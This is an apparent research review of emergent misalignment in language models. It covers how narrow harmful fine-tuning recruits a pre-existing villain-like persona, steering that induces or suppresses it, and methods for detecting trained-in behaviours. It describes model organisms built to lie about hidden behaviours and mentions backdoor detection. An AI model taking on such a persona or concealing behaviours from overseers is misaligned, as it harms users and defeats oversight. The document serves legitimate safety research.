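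To find out where such features might come from, Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that activated the features most. Many were about fictional villains, domination or coercion. Training on these documents again might bring out the persona if the model had learned it from them, but fine-tuning on the human-written text produced at most 4.6% misaligned answers, and 32% of the answers in that run were incoherent. Fine-tuning Gemma 3 on questions and answers that GPT-4o-mini wrote with the same documents as inspiration produced 10.4% misaligned answers, with fewer than 10% of answers incoherent. Questions and answers inspired by random documents produced 4.0% misaligned answers.

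Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach an existing persona to the Assistant role. A harmful answer to a user shows the Assistant itself talking like a villain, whereas a story only shows how villains talk. This explains the difference well, but it isn't the only explanation, because the new answers differed from the documents in both format and phrasing, and the experiment doesn't show which of these caused the difference.

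### Reading the same words as two speakers

Nadaf avoided the problem of the fixed autoencoder by looking for the persona in a model with no harmful training. All of the measurements come from that one model, Qwen2.5 14B Instruct. In the extraction method, contrastive teacher forcing, the model first writes a response under a neutral system prompt, so the text is neither reckless nor especially careful. The method then compares activations in two passes over that response, one after a description of a reckless writer and one after a description of a careful one. A difference in activations shows that the model represents who is supposed to be writing, but not that it would behave differently as a result.

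Nadaf did this for 12 questions in each of four domains (medicine, finance, sport and code) and reduced the differences to a four-dimensional subspace per domain. To compare two of these subspaces, we can match up their directions as closely as possible and average the squared cosines of the angles θᵢ between them:

overlap = (cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The result is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for perpendicular ones. The same formula with two angles gives 0.5 for a floor and a wall, which share one line and are otherwise at right angles. The average overlap between the four domains was 0.513. Two random four-dimensional subspaces of a 5,120-dimensional space have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or 0.00078, so the domains have about 657 times the overlap expected by chance.

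This multiple is large mainly because chance overlap is so small. Nadaf also built subspaces for style and topic, and dividing their overlaps by the same chance level gives similar multiples:

| Contrast | Average overlap between domains | Multiple of chance |
|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.801 | 1,025 |
| Persona | 0.513 | 657 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 582 |

Almost any consistent difference between prompts would probably exceed chance by a factor of hundreds, so the direct comparison with style is more useful. About 82% of the shared persona subspace lay outside the style subspace, and Nadaf had decided in advance to treat the persona as distinct only if at least 70% did. Other style contrasts might capture more of it, though. The shared subspace also covers code, which matters because the best-known harmful dataset consists of code. It captures 89% of the code subspace and up to 94% of the others.

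### Producing the persona without training

If the original model already has the mechanisms for broad misalignment, it should be possible to activate them. Nadaf's steering experiment did this by adding the leading direction of the persona subspace at layers 18, 24 and 30. Misaligned answers peaked at 45.4%, compared with none for a random direction at the same strength. A model fine-tuned on harmful advice scored 27.7% on the same questions. The exact figure depends on the counting method, and counting every answer equally, including those close to the subject of the harmful training, gives 58.3% for the same responses.

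So the original model can behave this way without any change to its weights. But the direction came from descriptions of a reckless and harmful writer, and a suitable prompt might have a similar effect. Some of the effect could also come from moving the model away from its default persona, since the extracted subspace overlaps substantially with the Assistant Axis of Lu and colleagues (an average cosine of 0.565). Nadaf didn't repeat the injection with the overlapping part removed.

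The injection shows what the original model can do, but other evidence is needed to show that harmful training works the same way. Projecting the subspace out of a fine-tuned model removes about a third of its misaligned answers, and doing so throughout training prevents them from appearing. The trained persona therefore seems to depend on this subspace while it forms, but may also depend on something else afterward.

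Nadaf also looked for the persona's influence at the very start of training. The measure was a margin between two fixed answers of similar length to a question unrelated to the training data:

M = log P(misaligned answer) − log P(aligned answer)

Nadaf computed the first change that training would make to the weights, and how quickly that change would raise M, for insecure code and for the same code with an educational request. M rose faster without the educational request in 69% of 75 groups of questions. The inference account predicts this result, since the code is identical and only the writer's apparent intent differs.

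However, the difference between the two versions was only about 7% of the increase they shared, and ordinary helpful chat data raised M faster than insecure code did. Most of the early increase therefore has nothing to do with harmful intent. After training, the order was reversed: models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for those trained on the educational version. The first step is weak evidence for the inference account, and the injection and projection experiments are much stronger evidence.

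### Do separately trained models change in the same way?

Nadaf compared three published model organisms fine-tuned from the same 14B model, one on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous advice about extreme sports. Nadaf measured how each one's activations had shifted from the original model's. The three shifts scored 0.90 on an index where 1 means the same direction, while matched random adapters scored 0.11 (an adapter is a small trainable addition to a model's weights). The three models' score stayed between 0.84 and 0.94 across 24 layers.

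This index compares the organisms with one another, not with the subspace from the original model, so the link between the organisms and that subspace still depends on the projection experiments. Training in one domain also affected behaviour in the other. Financial training raised M on medical questions by 51 units of log-probability, and medical training raised it on financial questions by 11.

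The inference account also predicts that spreading the same amount of bad data over more subjects should cause more misalignment, because a writer who gives bad advice on four subjects is more clearly reckless than one who gives it on a single subject. The results fit this prediction only loosely. In a test that held the amount of bad data fixed, 26.9% of answers were misaligned after training on four subjects, compared with an average of 15.4% after training on one. But this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.15), and a mixture of two subjects reached 41%, more than four did. Nadaf found a more reliable effect in the probability of the misaligned answers, though one version of that comparison reversed when it used the full margin M.

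Models can shift in the same direction using different parts of the network. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) tested this by fine-tuning Qwen2.5 3B Instruct separately on each of the same three kinds of bad advice. For each fine-tuned model, they computed a direction at layer 23 from aligned and misaligned answers. They then copied the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned model into the original and measured how far this moved the original's activations towards the direction. Three of the 368 heads ranked among the top five in all three models.

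If the rankings were unrelated, we would expect about 368 × (5/368)³, or 0.001, heads to appear in all three top fives. But there are reasons to expect more overlap, since the three models started from the same weights and some heads may respond to almost any fine-tuning. Haseeb and Tahir also computed all three directions from the same set of answers, written by the medical model, and similar directions would tend to select similar heads.

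A second experiment shows more directly that the heads affect behaviour. While each fine-tuned model was generating text, Haseeb and Tahir replaced the outputs of its top five heads with those of the original model. For comparison, they did the same with random heads from the same layers.

| Misaligned answers | Medical | Finance | Sports |
|---|---|---|---|
| No replacement | 38.9% | 50.7% | 41.7% |
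| Top five heads replaced | 22.9% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| Five random heads replaced (average of ten sets) | 33.5% | 55.3% | 42.6% |

Replacing the top five heads did not make the answers less coherent. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each, but the effect is large for the finance and sports models. It's smaller for the medical model, where replacing random heads accounts for about a third of the reduction.

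The three shared heads are also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir copied the heads' outputs from one fine-tuned model into another and measured the preference for misaligned answers. On average, the copied outputs restored 59% to 119% of the effect of the receiving model's own heads, so the heads probably do similar work in each model. This fits selection well, but training started from the same weights all three times, so it could also have built similar new mechanisms in the same places each time. The experiment also doesn't show which weights training had to change, because a head's output can change when earlier layers send it different activations.

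### When training builds something else

The answer may depend on the method of training. Full fine-tuning can change every weight in a model, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes them and learns a small correction to each weight matrix W:

W′ = W + BA

If W has 5,120 rows and columns, it contains about 26 million numbers. At rank 32, B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows, so together they contain about 330,000. All the organisms Nadaf compared were LoRA models.

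Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, trained the larger Qwen2.5 32B on the same insecure code with both methods. They measured how far its activations moved along a direction from aligned to misaligned answers, and how strongly the change in weights was concentrated on that direction. These are the results for the instruction-tuned version:

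| | LoRA, rank 32 | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers | 3.4% | 0.3% |
| Cosine of the activation shift with the persona direction | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Concentration of the weight change, relative to chance | 3.7 times | 1.4 times |

Only LoRA produced more misalignment than training on secure code. As the LoRA rank rose from 1 to 64, misalignment fell from 10.4% to 1.3%, while the model wrote insecure code more often. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a tightly constrained update reuses the existing persona because this is an easy way to make insecure code more likely, while a less constrained update can learn the coding habit separately. If so, both explanations are right, and which one applies depends partly on how tightly the update is constrained.

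Some of the evidence for this is fragile. When Drake and Eberstadt measured the activation shifts on text unrelated to misalignment, both methods moved the instruction-tuned model slightly or clearly away from the persona, though full fine-tuning still moved it furthest. The weight change was also no longer concentrated when they built the persona direction another way. Training the 7B and 14B models on insecure code with LoRA caused little misalignment at any rank.

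Full fine-tuning can also produce the harmful persona. After full fine-tuning on openly bad medical advice, about 22% of the 32B model's answers were misaligned. A model can learn to write insecure code without otherwise changing how it speaks, because such code can look ordinary. There may be no equally narrow way to learn to give bad medical advice, which is already close to the harmful behaviour that the tests measure.

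*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, by Costa and Vicente, suggests that selecting a new persona for the Assistant also changes the other personas, which should have stayed much the same. They had models play 100 personas and answer each question in a moral questionnaire ten times, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose one of the two extreme ratings 19% of the time before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Each persona also answered repeated questions less consistently after fine-tuning. Across four model families, a measure of this consistency fell by 75% after insecure code and by 60% after secure code.

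Much of the damage therefore comes from fine-tuning in general, but harmful data makes it worse. The models showed no clear loss of general knowledge. Costa and Vicente propose that harmful training both changes the Assistant's persona and weakens the model's ability to keep personas apart. Alternatively, the new persona may show through whichever role the model plays, which would also make the roles more extreme. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) notes that the account of Marks and colleagues doesn't predict how coherent the new persona will be, so neither a coherent nor an incoherent persona would refute it.

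### How much is an artefact of the data?

Some of these changes might reflect superficial properties of the training answers, such as their length. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *An Emergent Mirage*, using the same 14B model as Nadaf. They trained it alternately on risky and safe financial advice. The risky advice made it misaligned, and about 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment. When they trained it on risky advice again, it stayed aligned.

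The immunity was an artefact of answer length. GPT-4o had written the safe answers for this experiment, and they were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, a second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again. The objection therefore applies mainly to claims about how easily a model can be repaired and how long the repair lasts. The long answers weren't part of the risky data that first made the model misaligned.

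Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the adapter's weights when misalignment appears, which earlier work had reported. They saw turns at various points in training, but these didn't consistently coincide with changes in behaviour, which is a reason to distrust turns as a sign of misalignment. This result has little bearing on Nadaf's subspace, which comes from the activations of a model that hadn't been fine-tuned on harmful data. Response length can't explain that subspace, because both passes used the same response.

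The objection applies more to the similarity between separately trained models. The three organisms learned from the same kind of synthetic advice, and the answers in their datasets may be similar in length, tone and confidence. Any of these could push the activations in a common direction. Random adapters don't control for this, because they haven't learned from text. A better comparison would be three adapters trained on good advice in the same domains, with answers of the same length and tone. If the similarity between their shifts were also close to 0.90, a harmful persona would explain little of the agreement.

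Human-written data also suggests that the form of the answers matters. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several human datasets, including vulnerable code and wrong answers to mathematics questions. Misalignment stayed below 1% once they excluded models that had become too incoherent. Vetter and colleagues got a similar result with their web documents. Mistakes by real people may be poor evidence of a malicious author, since most people who write a vulnerable function don't mean any harm. But the human datasets differ from the synthetic ones in format and quality, and an experiment would have to match these before attributing the lower misalignment to the author's apparent intent.

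## Is a trained-in harmful persona easier to locate than harm in the untouched model?

If we have a model from before and after harmful training, we can subtract the earlier activations from the later ones to see what the training changed. We can't do this for harm already in the original model, because no earlier, harmless version exists to compare it with. A trained-in persona should therefore be easier to locate, but locating it could mean noticing that something has changed, recognising the persona in new text, or finding a direction that controls it.

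### Traces in unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, looked for the change without using any text related to the training. They ran each fine-tuned model and its original on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text, recorded the residual stream at the middle layer for the first five tokens, and averaged the difference at each position j:

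dⱼ = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢⱼ − h⁰ᵢⱼ)

Here hᵢⱼ is the fine-tuned model's activation at position j of sample i, h⁰ᵢⱼ is the original model's, and N is the number of samples. If training had changed only how the model answers medical questions, for example, we would expect dⱼ to be close to zero on random web pages.

The team interpreted the differences dⱼ in two ways. They used Patchscope, which inserts dⱼ into a prompt that gets the model to repeat a token, and recorded which tokens the model predicted. They also added dⱼ to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered 20 ordinary requests. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the predicted tokens included "stocks" and "investments". With dⱼ added, that model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a pitch for high-growth stocks.

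Minder and colleagues tested 33 model organisms built on seven models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had trained on bad advice that causes emergent misalignment, six played a game with a secret word, and one had picked up a preference for cats from lists of numbers. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify the purpose of each model's training.

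| What the agent received | Questions it could ask | Broad purpose identified | Grade of 4 or 5 out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference results | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Difference results | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Ordinary answers only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

This is good evidence that narrow training is easy to notice, but weaker evidence about personas, because the agent could pass on the misaligned models just by naming the subject of the training data. Without asking any questions, it detected bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six misaligned models. The traces may therefore reveal a subject such as finance more clearly than a trait such as recklessness.

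Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces come from overfitting. All the training samples concern the same thing, so a model can predict them better by representing that thing all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned model's activations that lies along the difference with the corresponding part from the original:

h ← h + (b·h⁰ − b·h)b

where b is the difference scaled to length 1. In three models trained on false facts, this made predictions of the training documents worse. In two of the three, it also made predictions of unrelated text better, as we would expect if the model had overfitted. For comparison, the team repeated the edit with differences between two randomly chosen activations of the original model. This is a stricter control than a random vector.

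They also warn that such models may be poor stand-ins for ordinary ones. Broad chat training left little or no trace in their tests. Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents weakened the traces substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no agent's average grade was above 2. A company that accidentally trained in a harmful persona would probably have used a lot of other data too, so the trace could be much fainter. Still, comparison with a reference is useful for more than artificial faults. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, used it to flag both backdoors and censorship in models as released.

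### Adding the difference to the original model

The difference in activations between a fine-tuned model and the original could reflect the topic of the training data and be unrelated to the harm. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested this by adding the difference to the original model's activations. They fine-tuned six open models on insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the coding requests alone, and averaged the differences in activations over tokens and then over requests. The table shows how often four of the models gave harmful and coherent answers to StrongREJECT, a set of openly harmful requests.

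| Model | Original | Fine-tuned | Original with three times the difference added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% |

Differences from models trained on secure code had no comparable effect, so training on code alone doesn't explain the result. The harmful effect also seems to depend on fairly few dimensions. When Cao and colleagues kept only the part of the difference inside a small subspace, harmful answers increased quickly as the subspace grew to four dimensions and levelled off at ten.

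But the steered models behave differently from the fine-tuned ones. In Gemma and Llama, fine-tuning slightly reduced harmful answers on this test, while steering with the difference taken from those same fine-tuned models raised them considerably. Steering strength probably explains part of this. In a separate test on Qwen3.5 27B, steering with the difference at its measured size produced harmful answers only 0.3% of the time. The rate reached 37.4% at two and a half times that size and fell to zero at five times, when only 4 of 313 answers were coherent.

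So at the size that training had produced, the difference had almost no effect. The edit only approximates the trained model, because Cao and colleagues changed only some layers, and only during the prompt and the first few tokens of the answer. The result suggests that the direction can produce harm when amplified, but doesn't show that it explains the fine-tuned model's behaviour. The test also measures compliance with harmful requests, which Betley and colleagues found to be different from emergent misalignment. A direction that weakened refusals would raise compliance even if it had no connection with a harmful persona.

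Fine-tuning can also help when the usual extraction method fails. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) audited persona directions in two open models. They found no direction for one harmful trait in the original model but recovered one from a fine-tuned variant.

### Harmful directions in ordinary models

Many other harmful traits can be located in the original model. Nadaf found a persona subspace in a model with no harmful training, and Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, computed directions for 50 behaviours in an ordinary Llama 3.1 8B. For each behaviour, they wrote five prompts to bring it out and five to bring out its opposite or neutral behaviour, and combined each prompt with 20 questions. They took the difference between the two sets' average activations at layer 15, added it to the model's activations at various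 strengths, and had GPT-4.1 score the answers from 0 to 100. The table compares the average behaviour scores from steering with those from prompting the same model.

| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception and manipulation | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Persona archetypes, such as pirates and vegans | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

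Bas and Novak suggest that steering changes dispositions well but can't supply knowledge. Adding a Marie Curie direction may change the tone of an answer without adding facts about her life. If they are right, a reckless adviser persona should be relatively easy to steer, since recklessness is mostly a disposition.

The paper describes misalignment traits as among the most steerable, but this is mainly true of some traits when steering is compared with prompting. Steering gained most over prompting on hallucination, power-seeking and sycophancy, with a gain of more than 60 points on hallucination. Across the whole misalignment category, it scored only 1.9 points higher than prompting the same model. When steering strength was varied, misalignment traits peaked at lower scores than pirate traits or formatting habits, and declined sooner as strength increased.

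Across all trials, steered answers also scored much lower than prompted ones, averaging 44 out of 100 for relevance and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and 88. Both Nadaf and Vetter et al. treat answers with a coherence below 50 as incoherent, so their methods would exclude many answers of this quality. Bas and Novak mostly amplified behaviours, so their scores are weak evidence about suppression.

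Clean separation between positive and negative examples isn't enough reason to expect a direction to give good control. Braun found that steering was more reliable when the examples were further apart, but Bas and Novak found almost no correlation between separation and steering scores across their 50 behaviours (−0.045). Braun measured reliability, though, while Bas and Novak measured the average strength of the trait.

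Zeng and colleagues studied 53 traits in two newer models, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. They called a trait steerable if the unsteered model scored below 70 out of 100 for it and steering raised the score by at least 10 points. By this standard, 16 of 19 general traits were steerable in Qwen, but only 7 of the 18 they could classify were steerable in gpt-oss. The traits that steering increased most were often undesirable, such as exaggeration, sycophancy and hallucination. Scores for competence and helpfulness barely changed, partly because they were already high. Zeng and colleagues didn't test random vectors of the same length, so adding any vector of that length might produce some of the smaller increases.

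Training can even make a harmful behaviour harder to detect. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) compares lies that models told because of a prompt with lies they learned in fine-tuning. The researchers built 13 model organisms that mention a hidden behaviour in their reasoning but deny it in their answers. For example, one believes the user is female and uses feminine endings when translating into French, but claims not to know the user's gender. The researchers measured lie detection by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and the accuracy on honest answers, so guessing scores 0.5.

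Three detectors that use activations or answer probabilities had median balanced accuracies of 0.81 to 0.85 on prompted lies in the original models and 0.50 to 0.65 on trained-in lies. A fourth detector, which uses the model's written reasoning, scored 0.82 on trained-in lies, but Cooney and colleagues had chosen models whose reasoning reveals the lie.

This result counts against the idea that trained-in harm always has a clearer signal. However, the prompted lies were about trivia and the trained-in lies were about the model's own hidden behaviour, so some of the drop may come from the change of subject. Also, none of the detectors compared the trained model with its original, so they would have missed the traces that Minder and colleagues found.

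### Locating a change and locating its cause

The largest change in a model's activations need not be the one that causes the harm. Suppose that fine-tuning on bad medical advice raises a feature for medical vocabulary by 5 and a feature for recklessness by 0.5. Suppose also that each unit of the vocabulary feature adds 0.01 to the log-probability of a harmful answer, while each unit of recklessness adds 2. The contributions are then

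5 × 0.01 = 0.05 for vocabulary
0.5 × 2 = 1 for recklessness

The vocabulary feature changes ten times as much but contributes only a twentieth as much to the harm. If we rank features by how much they changed, we will look at the wrong one first.

Vetter and colleagues removed much of this problem by comparing each misaligned model with one trained on good advice in the same domain. The misaligned models gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the models trained on good advice. Even with this control, how much a feature rose didn't predict its effect in steering.

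Activation shifts may still be useful for a first search. Vetter and colleagues steered only features from the lists of large shifts, so their experiment shows that the order within those lists is uninformative, but not how features that hardly shifted would have performed.

The features that best produced harm weren't always the best at removing it. In Gemma 2 9B, subtracting a feature for megalomaniacal declarations reduced misaligned answers to about 1% across all three domains. But the strongest harm-inducing features in Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B didn't consistently suppress misalignment across domains. So a feature that makes an ordinary model harmful isn't necessarily one that the trained-in persona depends on. Restoring a feature that training had weakened sometimes worked well. In the medically trained Llama 3.1 8B, adding back a feature for the assistant's role reduced misaligned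 answers from 22.9% to 1.7%.

Dupré la Tour and Mossing developed a method that selects features by their estimated effect on the output. They take a prompt to which the misaligned model sometimes responds well and sometimes badly, and ask how much less likely the bad response would become if a feature were at its average level. Testing this separately for two million features would be too slow, so they use a linear approximation:

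score = −(g·d)((a − ā)·d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, d is the feature's direction, and g is the gradient of the loss, or how much the loss changes with each activation. The loss is the negative log-probability of the response. For the recklessness feature in the example, (a − ā)·d might be 0.5 and g·d would be −2, because more recklessness lowers the loss on a harmful response. The score is then −(−2)(0.5) = 1. A feature scores highly only if it strongly affects the loss and its level of activity is unusual. The researchers average the scores over tokens and subtract the score for the good response, so that features that help with both responses cancel out.

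They tried this on a model trained to give inaccurate health information, using 35 pairs of responses. The 100 highest-scoring features included more that could steer the model towards or away from misalignment than the 100 that had changed most, and had a larger average effect. The same was true for a second model, which validated users' beliefs too readily. The approximation is poor if the gradient changes much between a feature's current level and its average, so steering is still needed to check the scores.

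The top feature was the same in both models. It represents provocative and extreme rhetoric, and adding it increased both kinds of bad behaviour the most. So a search for features that cause bad behaviour can find one that has a strong effect but isn't specific to one harmful persona.

This method uses only one model, so it doesn't need the original for comparison. But it does need examples of the harmful behaviour, which an ordinary model almost never produces without a special prompt. Harmful fine-tuning could therefore make a persona easier to locate just by making it appear more often.

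### The method of training matters

The same learned behaviour can be much easier to find in one model than in another. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to train 61 models with three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the amount of data and the learning rate so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. One test used activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

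With these oracles, an investigator model identified the quirk on average 41.1% of the time in the directly trained models, but only 16.3% of the time in "student" models, which had learned the same quirk from those models' outputs. The quirk was also hard to find when the researchers put it into the data for a normal training stage. The ranking of the other methods varied between quirks and base models. The best results generally required access to a reference model, which supports comparing a trained model with its original.

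Szablewski and colleagues got a different result from Minder and colleagues when they mixed in unrelated data. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, adding an equal amount of unrelated data made the quirk harder to find in two, easier in two, and made little difference in four. One possible reason is that Szablewski and colleagues kept the strength of the behaviour constant. In the earlier experiment, mixing sometimes weakened what the model had learned, which would also weaken the traces of it.

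*AuditBench* found a similar dependence on how the models were trained. Its auditing agent identified hidden behaviours in 40.2% of runs on one set of models trained on synthetic documents, and tools that read or edit activations raised this to 46.9%. On comparable models trained on example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without these tools. Results from document-trained models alone could therefore overstate how easy trained-in behaviours are to locate.

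Damage from training can also affect how easily a trained-in behaviour is found. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, re-examined 19 of the models from the *Lottery* study with the logit lens, which converts activations at an intermediate layer into scores for words. The more general knowledge a model had kept, the more clearly the lens showed its quirk (a rank correlation of 0.76). In their own medical models, the relationship depended on the behaviour. Racial bias was more visible in models that had kept more medical accuracy, while gender bias was less visible in models that had kept more of their general chat quality.

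### A fair comparison

To find out whether training makes harm easier to locate, we would need the same harm in both kinds of model. One version of the experiment would prompt the original model to act as a reckless adviser and fine-tune a copy to act that way without the prompt. Both should give harmful answers to the same questions at the same rate, say 24%. Wang, Bau and Wallace provide a useful way to adjust the trained model. If W₀ contains the original weights and W₁ the trained ones, they use

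W = (1 − q)W₀ + qW₁

and choose q between 0 and 1. Lower values bring the model closer to the original, so a researcher could reduce q until the harmful rate matched. In one of their medical models, the target behaviour was almost unchanged at q = 0.8, and further reductions restored more of the lost ability at the cost of weakening the behaviour.

The two models can have equal rates for different reasons. Cooney and colleagues point out that a model trained to state a falsehood might believe it, lie about it or repeat it by reflex. Similarly, one model might take on a reckless character while another only learns to give bad advice. Testing both on subjects outside the training data would help distinguish these cases.

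The researcher should then compute a direction in each model from the same written answers, so that neither direction benefits from better examples. The layer, the tokens and the size of the edit relative to a typical activation should also be the same. The researcher could compute a third direction from the difference between the trained model and its original, but should report its results separately. If only this direction does well, the advantage comes from having a reference model, and the persona itself may be no easier to isolate.

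The result should also account for lost ability. If steering reduces the harmful rate from r₀ to r₁ and a test score from c₀ to c₁, we can compute

(r₀ − r₁) / (c₀ − c₁)

Suppose steering reduces the trained model's harmful answers from 24% to 6% and its score on a knowledge test from 70% to 67%. Harm falls by 6 points for each point of ability lost. If steering takes the prompted original model from 24% to 12% harmful answers and from 70% to 68% on the test, the ratio is also 6. The first result looks better only because the model lost more ability. When the loss is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large or undefined, so it is safer to plot harm against ability at several steering strengths and compare the models at the same loss. Researchers should count incoherent answers as lost ability and run the same test with a random direction of the same size.

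| Part of the comparison | Closest existing study | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour at the same rate | Szablewski and colleagues | A harmful persona and an original model that shows it |
| Prompted and trained-in versions | Cooney and colleagues | The same subject matter in both, and steering |
| Same questions for both models | Vetter and colleagues | A direction computed separately in the original |
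| Same layer, with several doses | Bas and Novak | A trained-in version of each behaviour |
| Ability kept after training | Wang, Bau and Wallace | Ability lost through suppression |

No study in the table tests both a trained-in harmful persona and harm in the untouched model. The evidence so far supports a limited advantage for trained-in harm. With access to the original model, researchers can more easily notice that narrow training has changed something and shortlist where the change might be. The evidence doesn't establish that the resulting direction suppresses harm with fewer side effects than one computed in the original. An experiment with one fine-tuned model wouldn't settle this, because Szablewski and colleagues found that the training method can change how visible a behaviour is even when its frequency stays the same. The comparison would need several trained copies, including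 at least one that learned the persona alongside a large amount of ordinary data.

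## How far does steering suppress the harmful persona while the model runs?

A persona that is easy to locate could still be hard to suppress. OpenAI's researchers reduced misaligned answers to below 1% in every misaligned version of GPT-4o they tested, while Nadaf removed only about a third of the misaligned answers from a smaller open model. Both steered the model as it ran, without changing its weights, but they made different edits and counted harm differently.

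### Subtracting the toxic persona feature

Adding the toxic persona feature had made the original GPT-4o harmful, so Wang and colleagues tried subtracting it from the fine-tuned models at every token. This suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code and in those trained on obviously wrong advice. The other nine features they had selected could suppress it too. They had chosen all ten because adding them to the original model caused harm, so subtracting them from the fine-tuned models was a partly separate test.

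The steering strengths tested ranged from 0.05 to 0.75 of a typical activation's length, in steps of 0.05. The strongest one that left at most 10% of answers incoherent was kept. This gives a good idea of how much suppression is possible, but few developers would release a model that gives incoherent answers one time in ten.

Steering could also damage the model in ways the score doesn't measure. The grader counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical. It put incoherent, absurd and off-topic answers in separate categories. A steered model could therefore score well by giving bland or mistaken answers, and the 10% limit would catch garbled text but not lost knowledge.

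### Adding back the helpful assistant

OpenAI's December 2025 follow-up, *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, took the opposite approach and added back features that harmful fine-tuning had made less active. It tested each of the 1,000 features whose activity had fallen most, adding the feature at every token with a strength of 0.4 times the median length of an activation.

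The feature that had fallen most was also the best at restoring good behaviour. With it added, less than 1% of answers were misaligned and less than 1% were incoherent in every misaligned model. Every other feature that reduced misalignment made the answers less coherent. Luck is an unlikely explanation, because this feature already ranked first before anyone had steered with it, though choosing the best of 1,000 features usually makes a result look somewhat better than it is.

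OpenAI calls one feature the "assistant persona" feature. In chats, it is most active on the marker that opens the assistant's turn, and no other feature is as active there. It also responds to explanatory web pages in a tone much like ChatGPT's. Adding it to the model's activations makes answers clear, neutral and practical, while subtracting it makes them abstract and whimsical.

Some of the benefit may come from this change of tone. The ten best features for restoring good behaviour include several for giving advice, but also one for sad news and another for formal documents. These two have little to do with being helpful, but they share a sober tone with the assistant feature, and that tone would be hard to combine with the comically evil voice that the toxic persona feature produces. A harmful persona that already sounds sober, such as a calm adviser who recommends dangerous investments,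 might be harder to suppress this way.

Adding a toxic or sarcastic feature to the original model makes it misaligned, but subtracting the most protective assistant features has a limited effect. Losing these features therefore doesn't seem to be enough to make a model harmful. OpenAI describes the misaligned features as driving the harmful behaviour and the assistant features as protecting against it.

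Vetter and colleagues found that adding back a feature for the assistant's role also worked in Llama 3.1 8B, so the result is less likely to depend on a quirk of GPT-4o or OpenAI's autoencoder.

### Removing the persona subspace

In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf projected out the subspace that separates reckless from cautious writers in the original model. This removed up to four dimensions at each of layers 18, 24 and 30 while a published model organism wrote its answers.

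| Edit while the model runs | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | 27.9% |
| Persona subspace removed | 17.7% |
| Random subspace removed | 28.2% |

Nadaf reports this as a reduction of 36.0% (95% interval 16.6% to 51.9%), compared with −1.6% for the random subspace. Both percentages seem to be measured from a starting rate of 27.7%, the average for Nadaf's own fine-tuned models. The interval is wide, but its lower end is still well above the random subspace's result. However, the random subspace is a weak control, for the reason given earlier.

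Nadaf offers two explanations for the harm that remains. The trained-in persona may also affect behaviour through other routes, or the edit may be too weak to block the one it targets. The edit does seem able to block a simpler route, since none of 2,800 responses were misaligned when Nadaf applied it to a model organism built from a single steering direction. We would expect this if that direction lies mostly inside the subspace. Ordinary fine-tuning changes many weights, so it could easily use directions outside the subspace too.

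Another possibility is that later layers restore the persona. The model has 48 layers, so 17 of them come after the last edit, and each can add something along the removed directions. Lu and colleagues found that their edit was useful only when it covered several neighbouring layers. Repeating Nadaf's experiment with an edit at every layer from 18 onwards would help separate the two explanations. If the rate stayed near 17.7%, other directions would probably be responsible for the rest.

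### Why one edit leaves most of the harm and another almost none

| | OpenAI | Nadaf |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5 14B |
| Edit | Add one feature | Remove a subspace |
| Source of the direction | Comparison with misaligned models | Original model only |
| Counts as misaligned | Malicious, illegal or unethical answers | Alignment below 30 and coherence of at least 50, out of 100 |
| Misaligned answers after the edit | Below 1% | 17.7% |

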